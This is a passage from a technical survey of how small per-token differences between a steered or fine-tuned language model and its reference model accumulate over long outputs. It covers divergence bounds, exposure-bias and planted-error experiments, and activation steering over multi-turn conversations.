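Suppose that every step can add a penalty of up to 1, for example whenever a run is off track. The expected penalty at step $t$ depends only on the first $t$ steps, so it changes by at most $t\tau$. Summed over the run, the expected total changes by at most about $\tau T^2/2$. This bound grows in proportion to $T^2$, whereas the earlier bound for the same two models grows in proportion to $T$. The table gives both, along with the versions based on $\kappa$, the largest per-step KL.

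| Quantity | Limit from total variation | Limit from KL | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the probability of one event | $T\tau$ | $\sqrt{T\kappa/2}$ | 1 |
| Change in a cost of up to 1 per step, summed over the run | about $\tau T^2/2$ | about $0.47\,T^{3/2}\sqrt{\kappa}$ | $T$ |

If an answer has 4,096 tokens and the KL is at most 0.0001 per token, the sequence KL is at most 0.41, so no event's probability changes by more than about 0.45. An event with a 10% chance under the reference model could have up to a 55% chance under the changed one. The limit on accumulated cost is about 1,240 out of a possible 4,096.

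The bound is much tighter if the KL is added up over all tokens before it is converted to total variation. Converting each token first gives a limit of 0.007 per token, and 4,096 of these add up to 29, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Coin tosses show why adding up the KL first gives a much smaller number. A coin that lands heads 50.7% of the time has a KL of about 0.0001 per toss from a fair one. In 4,096 tosses it produces on average 29 more heads than a fair coin, but the number of heads typically varies by about 32 by chance. The probability of more than 2,062 heads rises from about 33% to 67%. This change of about 0.35 is the largest for any event, and it is not far below the bound of 0.45.

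The same bound reaches 1 at 20,000 tokens and 2.2 at 100,000. Since no probability can change by more than 1, the bound gives no information from 20,000 tokens onward. This is partly because the bound is loose, but actual differences can also be large. After 100,000 tosses, the chance of exceeding a suitable number of heads differs between the two coins by 97 percentage points. To guarantee by this method that no event's probability changes by more than 5 percentage points over 100,000 tokens, a developer would need an average KL of at most 0.00000005 per token.

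Practical steering is much stronger than that. The gentlest method in Entesari and colleagues' comparison averaged at least 0.0018 per token on their measure. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), a paper on steering agents, describes in its appendix how it sets the strength at each token to the largest value that keeps the KL under a threshold. Such a cap makes the chain rule easy to apply, but a cap of 0.01, for example, would give a guarantee for fewer than 200 tokens.

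### Bounds for reinforcement learning

Some much larger numbers in this literature concern a different quantity. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies training in which one copy of a model generates answers and another copy learns from them. The copies differ because the learning copy has been updated since the answers were generated, and because the two run on different software, a mismatch that can itself destabilise training. The trainer wants to know how the expected reward will change, but has answers only from the generating copy.

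Let $\rho_t$ be the learning copy's probability for token $t$ divided by the generating copy's. The exact correction for a whole answer multiplies these ratios together, which makes estimates very noisy for long answers. Practical methods use a surrogate objective that adds up the effects of the tokens separately. For two tokens,

$$\rho_1\rho_2 - 1 = (\rho_1-1) + (\rho_2-1) + (\rho_1-1)(\rho_2-1)$$

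and the surrogate leaves out the last term, the interaction between the two changes. Li and colleagues bound the error that such omissions cause. An answer of 4,096 tokens has about 8.4 million pairs of tokens, and the classical bound in effect allows an error of $4\tau^2$ for each pair, or $2T(T-1)\tau^2$ altogether. With a KL of at most 0.0001 per token, that comes to 1,677, while the highest possible reward is 1.

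The figure of 1,677 limits how badly the surrogate could misstate the change in expected reward, not the change itself. The limit for an event also applies to a reward between 0 and 1, so under these assumptions the expected reward cannot change by more than 0.45. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the change by weighting each token with the product of all the ratios up to that point. This removes the surrogate error, although the model has changed just as much. To keep training stable, *EPIC* then uses the $t$-th root of the product at token $t$, so the formula is no longer exact.

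The 2025 paper by Li, Liu and colleagues also derives tighter bounds on the surrogate's error.

| Bound | Assumptions besides a KL of at most 0.0001 per token | Value at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 1,677 |
| Coupling, with probabilities capped at 1 | None | 114 |
| Pinsker's inequality applied to the text so far | None | 35.0 |
| Mixed, KL version | Sequence KL of 0.01 | 8.2 |
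| Mixed, total variation version | Total variation of at most 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the sequence | 4.1 |

The last two values depend on assumptions beyond the per-token limit. Under that limit alone, the sequence KL can reach 0.41, and using 0.41 instead of 0.01 in the formula behind 8.2 gives 52. Without the extra assumptions the best value is 35.0, and the formula behind it gives a value below 1 only for answers shorter than about 380 tokens. The paper rejects 1,677 because the maximum reward is 1. By that standard 4.1 is also too high, although the paper describes its guarantees as non-vacuous.

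In these error bounds, a change at an early token counts for more than the same change later. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the weight on token $t$ is proportional to $T-t$, the number of tokens still to come. They therefore set stricter limits on early tokens and also limit the running average. Capping the running average at half the per-token limit gives a bound half the size of the classical one, but it still grows with $T^2$. The chain rule weights all tokens equally, so a KL of 0.001 adds the same amount to the sequence KL at the start of a run as at the end.

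### Average and maximum divergence

Li and colleagues (2025) prove by example that a small average divergence does not limit the largest one. In their example, two models agree in every context except one, which occurs with probability $p$ and in which the KL between them is 1. The sequence KL is then $p$, which can be arbitrarily close to zero while the largest per-step KL stays at 1.

They conclude that controlling the average is not enough. Whether that is true depends on the guarantee one wants. If $p$ is one in 10,000, the two models behave identically in 9,999 runs out of 10,000, and no event's probability changes by more than 0.0001. The bound on event probabilities requires only the sum of the average divergences on the reference model's text. Even for the surrogate's error, Qi and colleagues give a bound that doesn't use a maximum. When the highest reward is 1, this bound is four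 times the summed average total variation, which is no more than 18 for a sequence KL of 0.01 over 4,096 tokens.

The maximum matters when the model is used in different contexts from those in the test. Suppose the rare context is a customer threatening to sue. It might come up once in 10,000 test conversations but in every conversation at a law firm. A user who knows about it can also create it on purpose. A limit that holds in every context would still give protection in these cases, but the average from the test would not.

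An average per token can also mislead because it divides by the length. If 2% of positions had a KL of 0.5 and the rest had none, the average would be 0.01, but the sum over 4,096 tokens would be about 41. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using the trained versions' solutions to competition mathematics problems. The next-token distributions were almost the same at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for another. Yet when the team let a trained version choose a small fraction of the tokens in the base model's solutions, the base model recovered the gain from training. Replacing a similarly small number of the trained version's choices with the base model's removed the gain. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example solutions, changed the distributions at far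 more positions.

### Whether the cloning bounds carry over

A cloned controller can fail badly after a mistake because its training never covered the states that follow, as in Ross and Bagnell's three-state example. A steered or lightly fine-tuned language model is less likely to fail this way, because it was trained on a wide range of text, including errors and their corrections, and a small intervention probably preserves most of what it learned. If the reference model would undo its last edit after a failed test, the changed model often would too.

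Suppose the total variation distance is at most $\tau$ in every context, including contexts the reference model would never reach on its own. The mixed-run argument of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell then bounds the extra cost by $uT\tau$. As before, $u$ is the most that one action can change the total cost if the reference model makes all the later choices, so the extra cost can grow quadratically only if the consequences of some actions last for much of the run. Staying this close to a capable reference model in every context rules out the quadratic growth that a cloned controller can show merely because it never learned how to recover.

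A test on the reference model's text can't establish that the models are close in every context, because the intervention may have a larger effect in the contexts it creates. Entesari and colleagues analyse how the sequence KL responds to a slight change in the steering vector at one token. Part of the response is the direct effect on that token, and the rest comes from later tokens, because different text now precedes them. For vectors added just before the output layer, they prove that the later part shrinks with the square of the vectors' size, whereas the direct part shrinks only in proportion to it. Over a fixed number of tokens, the reference model's text is therefore enough to predict the effect of sufficiently weak steering well. The upper bound on the later part grows as more tokens follow, and the result doesn't guarantee this accuracy for strong steering. Vectors added just before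 the output layer also leave the key-value cache unchanged, unlike steering at earlier layers.

The contexts an intervention creates could also bring the models closer together. Once a conversation contains several formal replies, the reference model tends to write formally as well. The per-step divergence then falls, even though the reference model would not have produced that conversation by itself.

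A more serious problem for the optimistic view is that recovery may be rare even in the reference model. Suppose the reference model has a 1% chance per tool call of getting back on track, and so stays off track for 100 calls on average. A total variation distance of 0.005 in those contexts could cut the chance to 0.5% and double the average to 200 calls. If the reference model had a 50% chance of recovering per call, the same distance would make almost no difference. The reference model is also not an expert in the sense used in the cloning theory. It may make things worse after a mistake, and a changed model that closely resembles it will do the same.

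### Why an upper bound is not a forecast

These bounds count every difference between the models as a push towards the outcome in question. In a real run, most differences are unrelated to that outcome, and some cancel out. Moving 5 percentage points of probability from "Sure" to "Certainly" adds as much to total variation as moving them from a safe command to a destructive one. The coupling bound also ignores recovery. With one mistake per thousand steps, it allows a 100% chance of being off track at step 1,000, whereas the chance was 1% in the two-state chain with the fastest recovery.

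Experiments on cloning show how large this gap can be. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trained clones of expert controllers for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They scaled the rewards so that the possible total did not depend on the length of the run. As runs got longer, the difference between clone and expert stayed the same for the robot and shrank slightly for the game, although the worst-case bound grows with run length. These errors were learned, though, rather than imposed by something like a fixed steering vector. Foster and colleagues also acknowledge that cloning is probably unstable in some practical settings, and that existing theoretical assumptions are often too coarse to explain why.

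A low bound is still valuable, because it rules out a large change as long as its assumptions hold. A bound above the highest possible value is no evidence of danger or of safety. To forecast what will happen, one needs a model of how the effect of one step carries over to the next. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, use a simple one to design a controller that decides which tokens to steer. They measure how strongly the model's activation points in the desired direction and assume that a fraction $\phi$ of any shift persists to the next token, while each steered token adds a fixed amount $g$. If the developer steers every token, the average shift after $t$ tokens is

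$$g\,\frac{1-\phi^t}{1-\phi}$$

With $\phi = 0.9$ and $g = 0.1$, the shift is 0.65 after 10 tokens and 0.99 after 50, and it never exceeds 1. The behaviour settles at a constant offset, even if the sequence KL keeps growing with every token. With $\phi = 1$, the shift would grow by 0.1 per token without limit. Eshraghi and colleagues assume $\phi$ is below 1, and they claim their stability guarantee only for this linear approximation, not for a real model generating text.

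## Experiments: whether a model's own errors cause further errors

If the errors already in a model's context make new ones more likely, a small per-step change could do much more damage than the two-state chain predicts, because the chain assumes a constant error rate. Researchers have argued about this since 2015. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which they plant errors in a model's context and examine what the model does next.

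### The dispute over exposure bias

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, thought the main problem with teacher forcing was that an early mistake leads the model into unfamiliar contexts. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, randomly gives the model either the true previous token or its own prediction for each token during training, and uses the model's predictions more often as training goes on. The method raised an image-captioning model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6.

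That improvement is weak evidence that errors had been compounding. When Bengio and colleagues replaced the model's own predictions with random words, the score still rose to 29.2, so part of the gain may come from training on noisy input.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named "exposure bias" in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They also found a flaw in scheduled sampling, which always uses the next word of the original text as the training target, even when the model has written different words. If the original is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", training pushes it to write "walk" again. They instead rewarded the model for the quality of whole sequences it generated. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* later objected that work of this kind had not shown that its gains came from reducing exposure bias.

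He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tried to measure exposure bias directly. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue both passages from real articles and passages it had written. If exposure bias is serious, the continuations of real text should be better, and the gap should widen as the passages get longer. On several automatic measures the gap was about 1% or less, and it did not widen noticeably between 20 and 60 tokens. Human raters saw a gap of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the passage, again with no clear trend.

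Another test by He and colleagues resembles a comparison between a changed model and a reference model. They treated one trained model as the source of correct text and trained a smaller model on its output. They then compared the two models' next-token distributions in contexts that each had written. The average total variation distance was at most 1% larger in the smaller model's contexts than in the larger model's. A teacher-forced test would therefore have closely estimated the distance in free running.

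The models did worse when He and colleagues deliberately damaged the context. Shuffling the words in the context nearly doubled a related measure of divergence. But the effect faded as the model wrote more text. He and colleagues call this self-recovery.

Recovery here means returning to normal-looking text. After a shuffled passage about an air force officer, the model wrote fluently about wing commanders and aerial victories, but the test did not require those victories to be real. The passages were also short, at most about 100 tokens. He and colleagues acknowledge that a model that ignored its context entirely would pass their tests.

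### Accumulated error over 512 tokens

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* used longer texts and reached the opposite conclusion. It tested a 117-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The model received the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and continued the text up to a length of 512 tokens. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia served as the oracle, a stand-in for whatever process produces correct text.

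The error at each step is the KL divergence of the oracle's next-token distribution from the tested model's. Write $\varepsilon_l$ for the average error over the first $l$ tokens in the oracle's contexts, and $R_l$ for the total error over the first $l$ tokens in contexts that the tested model wrote. The paper then defines accumulated error and percentage excess error as

$$\mathrm{AccErr}(l) = \frac{R_l}{\varepsilon_l}, \qquad \mathrm{ExErr}(l) = 100\times\frac{R_l - l\,\varepsilon_l}{l\,\varepsilon_l}$$

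Accumulated error is the total error measured in steps, where one step's worth is the model's average error per step on the oracle's text. If the tested model is as close to the oracle on its own text as on the oracle's, 300 tokens contain 300 steps' worth of error and the excess is zero. If they contain 450 steps' worth, the excess is 50%.

In the paper's experiments, accumulated error grew faster than linearly with text length, while excess error grew roughly linearly. The size of the excess depended heavily on the method used to pick each token.

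| How the program picks tokens | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial texts | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy, always the most probable token | 61% | 90% |
| Sampling from the top 94% of the probability | 49% | 22% |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 17% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common | 25% | 16% |

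The paper describes the growth in accumulated error as near-quadratic, which seems too strong for an excess of this size. If the excess under greedy decoding rises at a constant rate from zero to 61% at 512 tokens, then doubling the length from 256 to 512 tokens multiplies the accumulated error by about 2.5. Linear growth would double it, and quadratic growth would quadruple it. At 512 tokens, the worst-case bound of $\varepsilon T^2$ would allow 512 times as much error as a run in which errors did not cause further errors, and the measured figure is 1.6 times.

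The same calculation explains part of the disagreement with He and colleagues. If the excess under plain sampling rises steadily to 39% at 512 tokens, it is only about 5% at 60 tokens. Also, one study used KL divergence, which has no upper limit, and the other used total variation, which has one.

A more serious problem is that the oracle is itself a small model, yet every disagreement with it counts as the tested model's error. Under greedy decoding, GPT-2 sometimes repeats one sentence endlessly. Wikipedia contains little text like that, so there is no reason to trust the oracle's predictions during such a loop, and growing disagreement may come as much from the oracle's errors as from the tested model's. A low excess also doesn't guarantee sensible text. At temperature 1.2, which had the lowest excess, one sample placed Fort Laramie in Mississippi.

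The result is still informative without the assumption that the oracle is right. The experiment then compares GPT-2 with a fine-tuned relative, and the two diverge 25% to 70% more on text that GPT-2 writes than on the oracle's text. A teacher-forced test would miss this increase, which is real but far below the worst case. It would also miss the effect of the decoding method, because the per-step error on given text is the same for all six decoding methods. Perplexity, the standard teacher-forced score, had a correlation of 0.9997 (on a log scale) with the average error on given text, but only 0.40 with the average error in free running.

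### Planting errors in the history

Neither study could cleanly separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of a longer context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated the two with a simple arithmetic task. The model receives a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. The prompt supplies all the necessary knowledge and the plan, so the model only has to carry out the plan.

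Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out their working, even the best model in the first experiment, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

A constant error rate could produce that result, so Sinha and colleagues also measured turn accuracy. This is the share of turns in which the model correctly updates the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an uncorrected mistake counts only once. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, which means the error rate was rising.

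To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, of which a chosen share were wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. The histories had the same format and number of turns, so any difference in accuracy between them must come from the errors. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of errors self-conditioning.

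Larger models stayed much more accurate over long tasks. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in their history were correct, but planted errors still reduced their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A model trained to produce likely continuations will tend to follow a series of wrong answers with another. If that is the mechanism, it would apply equally to other habits, such as replying formally.

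Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With their thinking mode on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern. They also suggest that the models may handle each turn independently, because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns and the new reasoning doesn't refer back to earlier answers.

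Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when prompted to write out their steps, although Sinha and colleagues found it hard to plant errors in those steps without creating contradictions. Telling the Gemma models to recheck their previous total helped at first, but the extra text filled their context, and their accuracy collapsed sooner than it did without rechecking.

Limiting the context window to the most recent turns also helped the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 sustain the task for longer. This both removes old errors and shortens the context, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. The short window works here only because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. A coding agent with the same window might no longer see the user's instructions.

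This is much better causal evidence than a correlation between early and late errors, because the experimenters chose how many errors each history contained. The main doubt is how far it carries over to ordinary use, since the planted errors were artificial and the highest error rates were far above what a good model produces. For a long run, the most relevant result is how much the first few errors raise the rate of later errors.

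### Feedback with and without a limit

Self-conditioning doesn't have to lead to collapse. Suppose the chance of an error at the next turn is

$$\varepsilon_0 + a f$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the error rate after a correct history, $f$ is the share of earlier turns that were wrong, and $a$ is the strength of the feedback. If $a$ is below 1, the expected error rate rises towards $\varepsilon_0/(1-a)$ and stays there.

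With $\varepsilon_0$ at 1% and $a$ at 0.5, the limit is 2%. The run contains about twice as many errors as it would without feedback, but the number still eventually grows linearly. With $a$ at 0.9, the limit is 10%, but the rate rises so slowly that it is only about 6% at turn 1,000. If $a$ is 1 or more, the formula sets no limit below 100%.

In a planted-error experiment, $a$ is the slope of the line that relates later errors to the planted error rate. The relationship may not be linear in real models. For example, a model might perform well despite scattered errors but fail once they become common. The slope at planted error rates near zero is the most useful, since real runs start with few errors.

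An increasing error rate can also have nothing to do with earlier errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which studies long chains of reasoning, models the error rate at step $d$ as $\varepsilon_0 + \gamma d/L$, even when every earlier step is correct. Here $\gamma$ and $L$ describe how quickly attention to earlier steps weakens. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of errors is then about

$$\varepsilon_0 T + \frac{\gamma T^2}{2L}$$

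This contains a quadratic term even without self-conditioning. The paper also reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely, so both effects may be present, and a curve of errors against length cannot separate them. Logs of agent runs have a similar problem because, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a difficult task can cause both the early errors and the late ones.

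### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system built on a small language model that completed more than a million dependent steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$ (1,048,575) moves. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution themselves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and failed with more.

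Meyerson and colleagues split the puzzle into single moves. For each move, their program made several separate calls to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Each prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but none of the earlier conversation. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next set of calls. The program threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were more often wrong.

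The remaining answers counted as votes, and the first answer to lead every other by three votes won. If each vote is correct with probability $p$ and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, a required lead of $k$ votes gives the correct answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, the chance of a wrong decision is about one in a billion per move, or 0.1% over the whole puzzle. Without voting, the expected number of wrong moves is about 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was only roughly true. One move needed 18 rounds of voting.

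Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rate on a sample of moves from puzzles of different sizes. The rate stayed stable as the number of disks grew. This is compatible with the results of Sinha and colleagues because the estimate used a form of teacher forcing, in which every earlier move was assumed to be correct and each prompt gave the true position. No call included a long history or any of the model's own mistakes, the two causes of rising error rates in the running-total task. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the same model would perform over a million moves in one continuous context.

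It does show that a developer can stop the feedback by controlling what goes into each prompt. This works when a short description captures the whole state of the task, as the position of the disks does, but few software projects can be summarised so easily.

Voting also offers less protection against a per-step intervention than against random mistakes, because a steering vector would affect every vote in the same direction. If it raised the probability of one wrong move above 50% in some position, requiring a larger lead would make that move more likely to win. The next call would then receive the wrong position with no history to check it against.

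### Evidence from 2026

A wrong value can remain in a run without causing new mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested this in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with thinking switched off. The model processed a ledger one record at a time, and each answer began with a count of the records so far. In 20 runs of 400 records, it never miscounted.

Serval then added 10 to a single count in the model's history, at about the hundredth record. Between 16 and 20 records later, the count was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. The model kept adding 1 correctly, with no visible increase in new mistakes, but it never corrected the inserted error, so the recovery rate in the two-state chain was zero over this period. The result may depend on the task, since adding 1 is much easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total.

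The model could correct its count when given the true one. When Serval put the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to it within two records. A single reminder was less reliable in a harder version of the task, which inserted irrelevant text before each record. Of 15 runs that had lost count, eight returned to the right count for at least five records, but four of those later lost it again.

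A second part of the ledger task, noticing when a record had appeared before, also got harder as the run went on. The model's rate of first errors on this part rose from 0.19% per record in the first half of the run to about 1.1% in the second. The rate also rose when Serval counted only runs with no earlier error of any kind, although that comparison rests on five late errors on each of two machines. At least part of the rise seems to come from the number of records and the distance between them.

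Models that reason before answering can keep exact values intact for longer. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls. The model had to carry four numbers from call to call, and one wrong digit would ruin the result. On one provider's servers, it got the right answer in 21 of the 34 runs it finished, which implies about 99.75% accuracy per call if every call was equally reliable. Another 71 runs ended without an answer, so only 20% of all runs succeeded. In the failed runs, a wrong number stayed wrong and spoiled the later steps.

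Success collapsed when Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, so deleting old reasoning isn't a general remedy for self-conditioning. The result also fits poorly with the suggestion that Qwen3 avoids self-conditioning because it cannot see its earlier reasoning. Training may explain the difference, since Sinha and colleagues say that Qwen3 learned to reason in conversations where the earlier reasoning was missing.

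There is also evidence that models can recover from errors within a single answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models often reached the correct answer after the experimenters had planted errors in their reasoning. A model can still revise its reasoning before it answers, but in a long conversation its earlier wrong answers are already in the history. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns when models kept the full history, even though the questions did not get harder. Replacing the history with a verified summary of the current state prevented the collapse. However, the summary removes a great deal of other text along with the wrong replies, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-conditioning.

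The evidence for newer commercial models is less direct. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 on long data-analysis tasks and classified their failures. Among the errors specific to long tasks, the most common was a step that was correct in itself but used a wrong result from an earlier turn. As in Serval's ledger, this carrying forward of a wrong value could happen even if the model made new mistakes at a constant rate.

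None of these 2026 studies repeats Sinha and colleagues' planted-error test on a current frontier model, so it is unclear whether seeing their own errors still makes the best models more error-prone, although it is well established that wrong values can persist. The Qwen3 result gives some reason to expect that reasoning models resist the effect, but it comes from one model family and a task in which the model can always recompute the correct total from the user's messages. An agent that has overwritten a file may have no record of the original contents.

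## Experiments: activation steering over long outputs and conversations

A developer can leave a steering vector on for as long as the model keeps writing, and its effect could fade, hold steady or build up over that time. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) points out that nearly all tests of steering use a single exchange, so they reveal little about how the effect changes. A few experiments from 2026 follow the output for longer, and their results at first seem to conflict. In one, common steering methods reduce a conversation to repetitive text within 20 turns, but in another, a vector works as well in the 50th paragraph of an answer as in the first.

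### The steering formula

The standard way to build a steering vector is the difference of means. The developer runs the model on texts that show a trait and on texts that don't, averages the activations at one layer within each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, scale such a vector to a length of 1 and add it in proportion to the activation's own length:

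$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \alpha\,\lVert h_{\ell,t}\rVert\,\hat v$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, $\hat v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ is the strength. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the added vector is a tenth as long as the activation. Activations are much longer in some layers and models than in others, so a vector of fixed size could be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another.

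The developer also has to choose which layer and which tokens to steer. Xenos and colleagues steer Qwen3-8B at layer 21 of 36, on every token it generates. Vitenko uses the same formula at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B, but only at paragraph breaks. Zhu and Zhu steer one to five tokens and then stop. Much of the apparent disagreement between experiments may come from the choice of tokens.

### Twenty turns of steered conversation

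Xenos and colleagues tested whether steering can keep a model on a topic, such as islands or pharmaceutical regulation, whatever the user asks about. They used five topics with six opening prompts each, for 30 conversations per steering method. Each conversation had 20 turns, with replies of up to 300 tokens. The follow-up questions came from a fixed list and referred back to earlier replies, so the model needed the conversation history to answer them. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the topic and for fluency, and a reply passed if it scored at least 1 on both.

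The table compares the average over the first three turns with the average over the last three.

| Method | On topic | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| RepE, which uses the main direction of variation in the examples | 30% → 34% | 39% → 6% | 15% → 2% |
| Linear-AcT, which maps ordinary activations onto those of on-topic text | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
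| Xenos and colleagues' own method | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No intervention | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

The difference-of-means vector put the topic into half of the replies at both the start and the end, but the writing deteriorated into repetition loops. With the system prompt, the replies stayed fluent but more of them went off topic, as often happens when an instruction is far back in a long context.

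Xenos and colleagues link the decline to the key-value cache, which they kept from turn to turn, including its altered states. But the looping text also remains in the history, and a model that sees a phrase repeated several times is more likely to repeat it again. Every method in the comparison kept both its cache and its text, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

Greedy decoding may have made the loops worse. The model always took the most probable token, with no penalty for repetition, and this method also produced the most repetition in the earlier GPT-2 experiment. Greedy decoding alone doesn't explain the loops, because the unsteered model used it too and stayed fluent for all 20 turns. Still, random sampling might have let the steered model escape some of them.

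The steering was also strong. Xenos and colleagues chose the settings for each method that gave the best result on the first turn, testing strengths in increments of a tenth of the activation's length. With the difference-of-means vector, a third of the early replies failed on fluency. Weaker steering might have lasted longer, and the test gives no direct evidence about steering that is barely noticeable in a single reply.

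A difference of means picks up anything that differs between the two groups of texts, including style, length and incidental subject matter. Xenos and colleagues try to filter out these incidental differences. They measure a concept's average activation relative to the average over many concepts, then keep only the part that lies in directions where the target concept varies more than the others do. To test this, they built vectors from examples of which about 90% came from one group of subjects. The unfiltered vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction of that group, and its score fell by 46%. The filtered vector had a similarity of 0.07, and its score fell by 12%.

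An impurity that does little harm in one reply could do more when it is added at every token for 20 turns. That would explain why the purified vector lasted longer, although the conversation test doesn't isolate this cause. The share of fluent replies also fell with the purified vector, from 98% to 83%. Its final lead over the system prompt, 80% against 71%, is weak evidence of a real difference. Each figure comes from 90 replies, and even if all of them were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The fall from 36% to 10% for the difference of means is much larger than chance would produce.

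Herbster and colleagues also saw repetition, in tests mainly on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They used the system prompt to instruct the model to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it towards honesty or compassion. An unsteered copy of the model played the user, for 5 turns in the honesty test and 10 in the compassion test. Steering every token by the same amount made the model repeat itself heavily within and across replies.

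Two selective methods caused much less repetition and kept the desired trait. Both measure where each token's activation lies along the honest–dishonest direction and change it only if it falls on the dishonest side of a boundary. One moves the activation to a fixed target on the honest side. The other reflects it across the boundary, so activations farther from the boundary change more. This fits the idea that the damage comes from steering tokens that didn't need it.

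### Fifty paragraphs without fading

Vitenko's vector shortens mathematical reasoning by making the model less likely to check its work. To see whether the effect fades, Vitenko ran Qwen3-1.7B on 120 questions, with answers of up to 6,144 tokens, and added the vector at every paragraph break with $\alpha = 1$. A control run added a random vector of the same length in the same places. Vitenko counted how many paragraphs began with an expression of doubt such as "Wait" or "Hmm".

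| Position in the answer | No steering | Steered | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 16–20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The vector removed 99% to 100% of the detected doubt at every position. The gap between the steered and unsteered models widened from 16 to 47 percentage points, but only because the unsteered model expressed more doubt later in an answer. Repetition fell over the course of the steered answers, whereas it rose in the 20-turn conversations. The random vector changed almost nothing, although it was as long as the activation it was added to, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

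Steering shortens answers, which weakens the test because fewer steered answers reach the later paragraphs. In a similar test, the same vector cut the average answer from about 2,160 tokens to 1,240. The steered answers that run to 50 paragraphs are probably unusual, and the last row of the table compares different sets of questions. The count also covers only English expressions of doubt, so it would miss any doubt expressed in Chinese. When Vitenko applied full-strength steering to competition problems, the model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers.

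Vitenko measured the effect of the cache more directly by replaying 789 steered answers, which averaged about 2,450 tokens and totalled 1.93 million. The vector typically made the token right after a steered paragraph break about 800 times as likely as without steering. Everywhere else, the vector could act only through the cache, and 99.1% of tokens had a probability within 20% of the unsteered value. Only 30 tokens had a probability that changed by more than a factor of ten.

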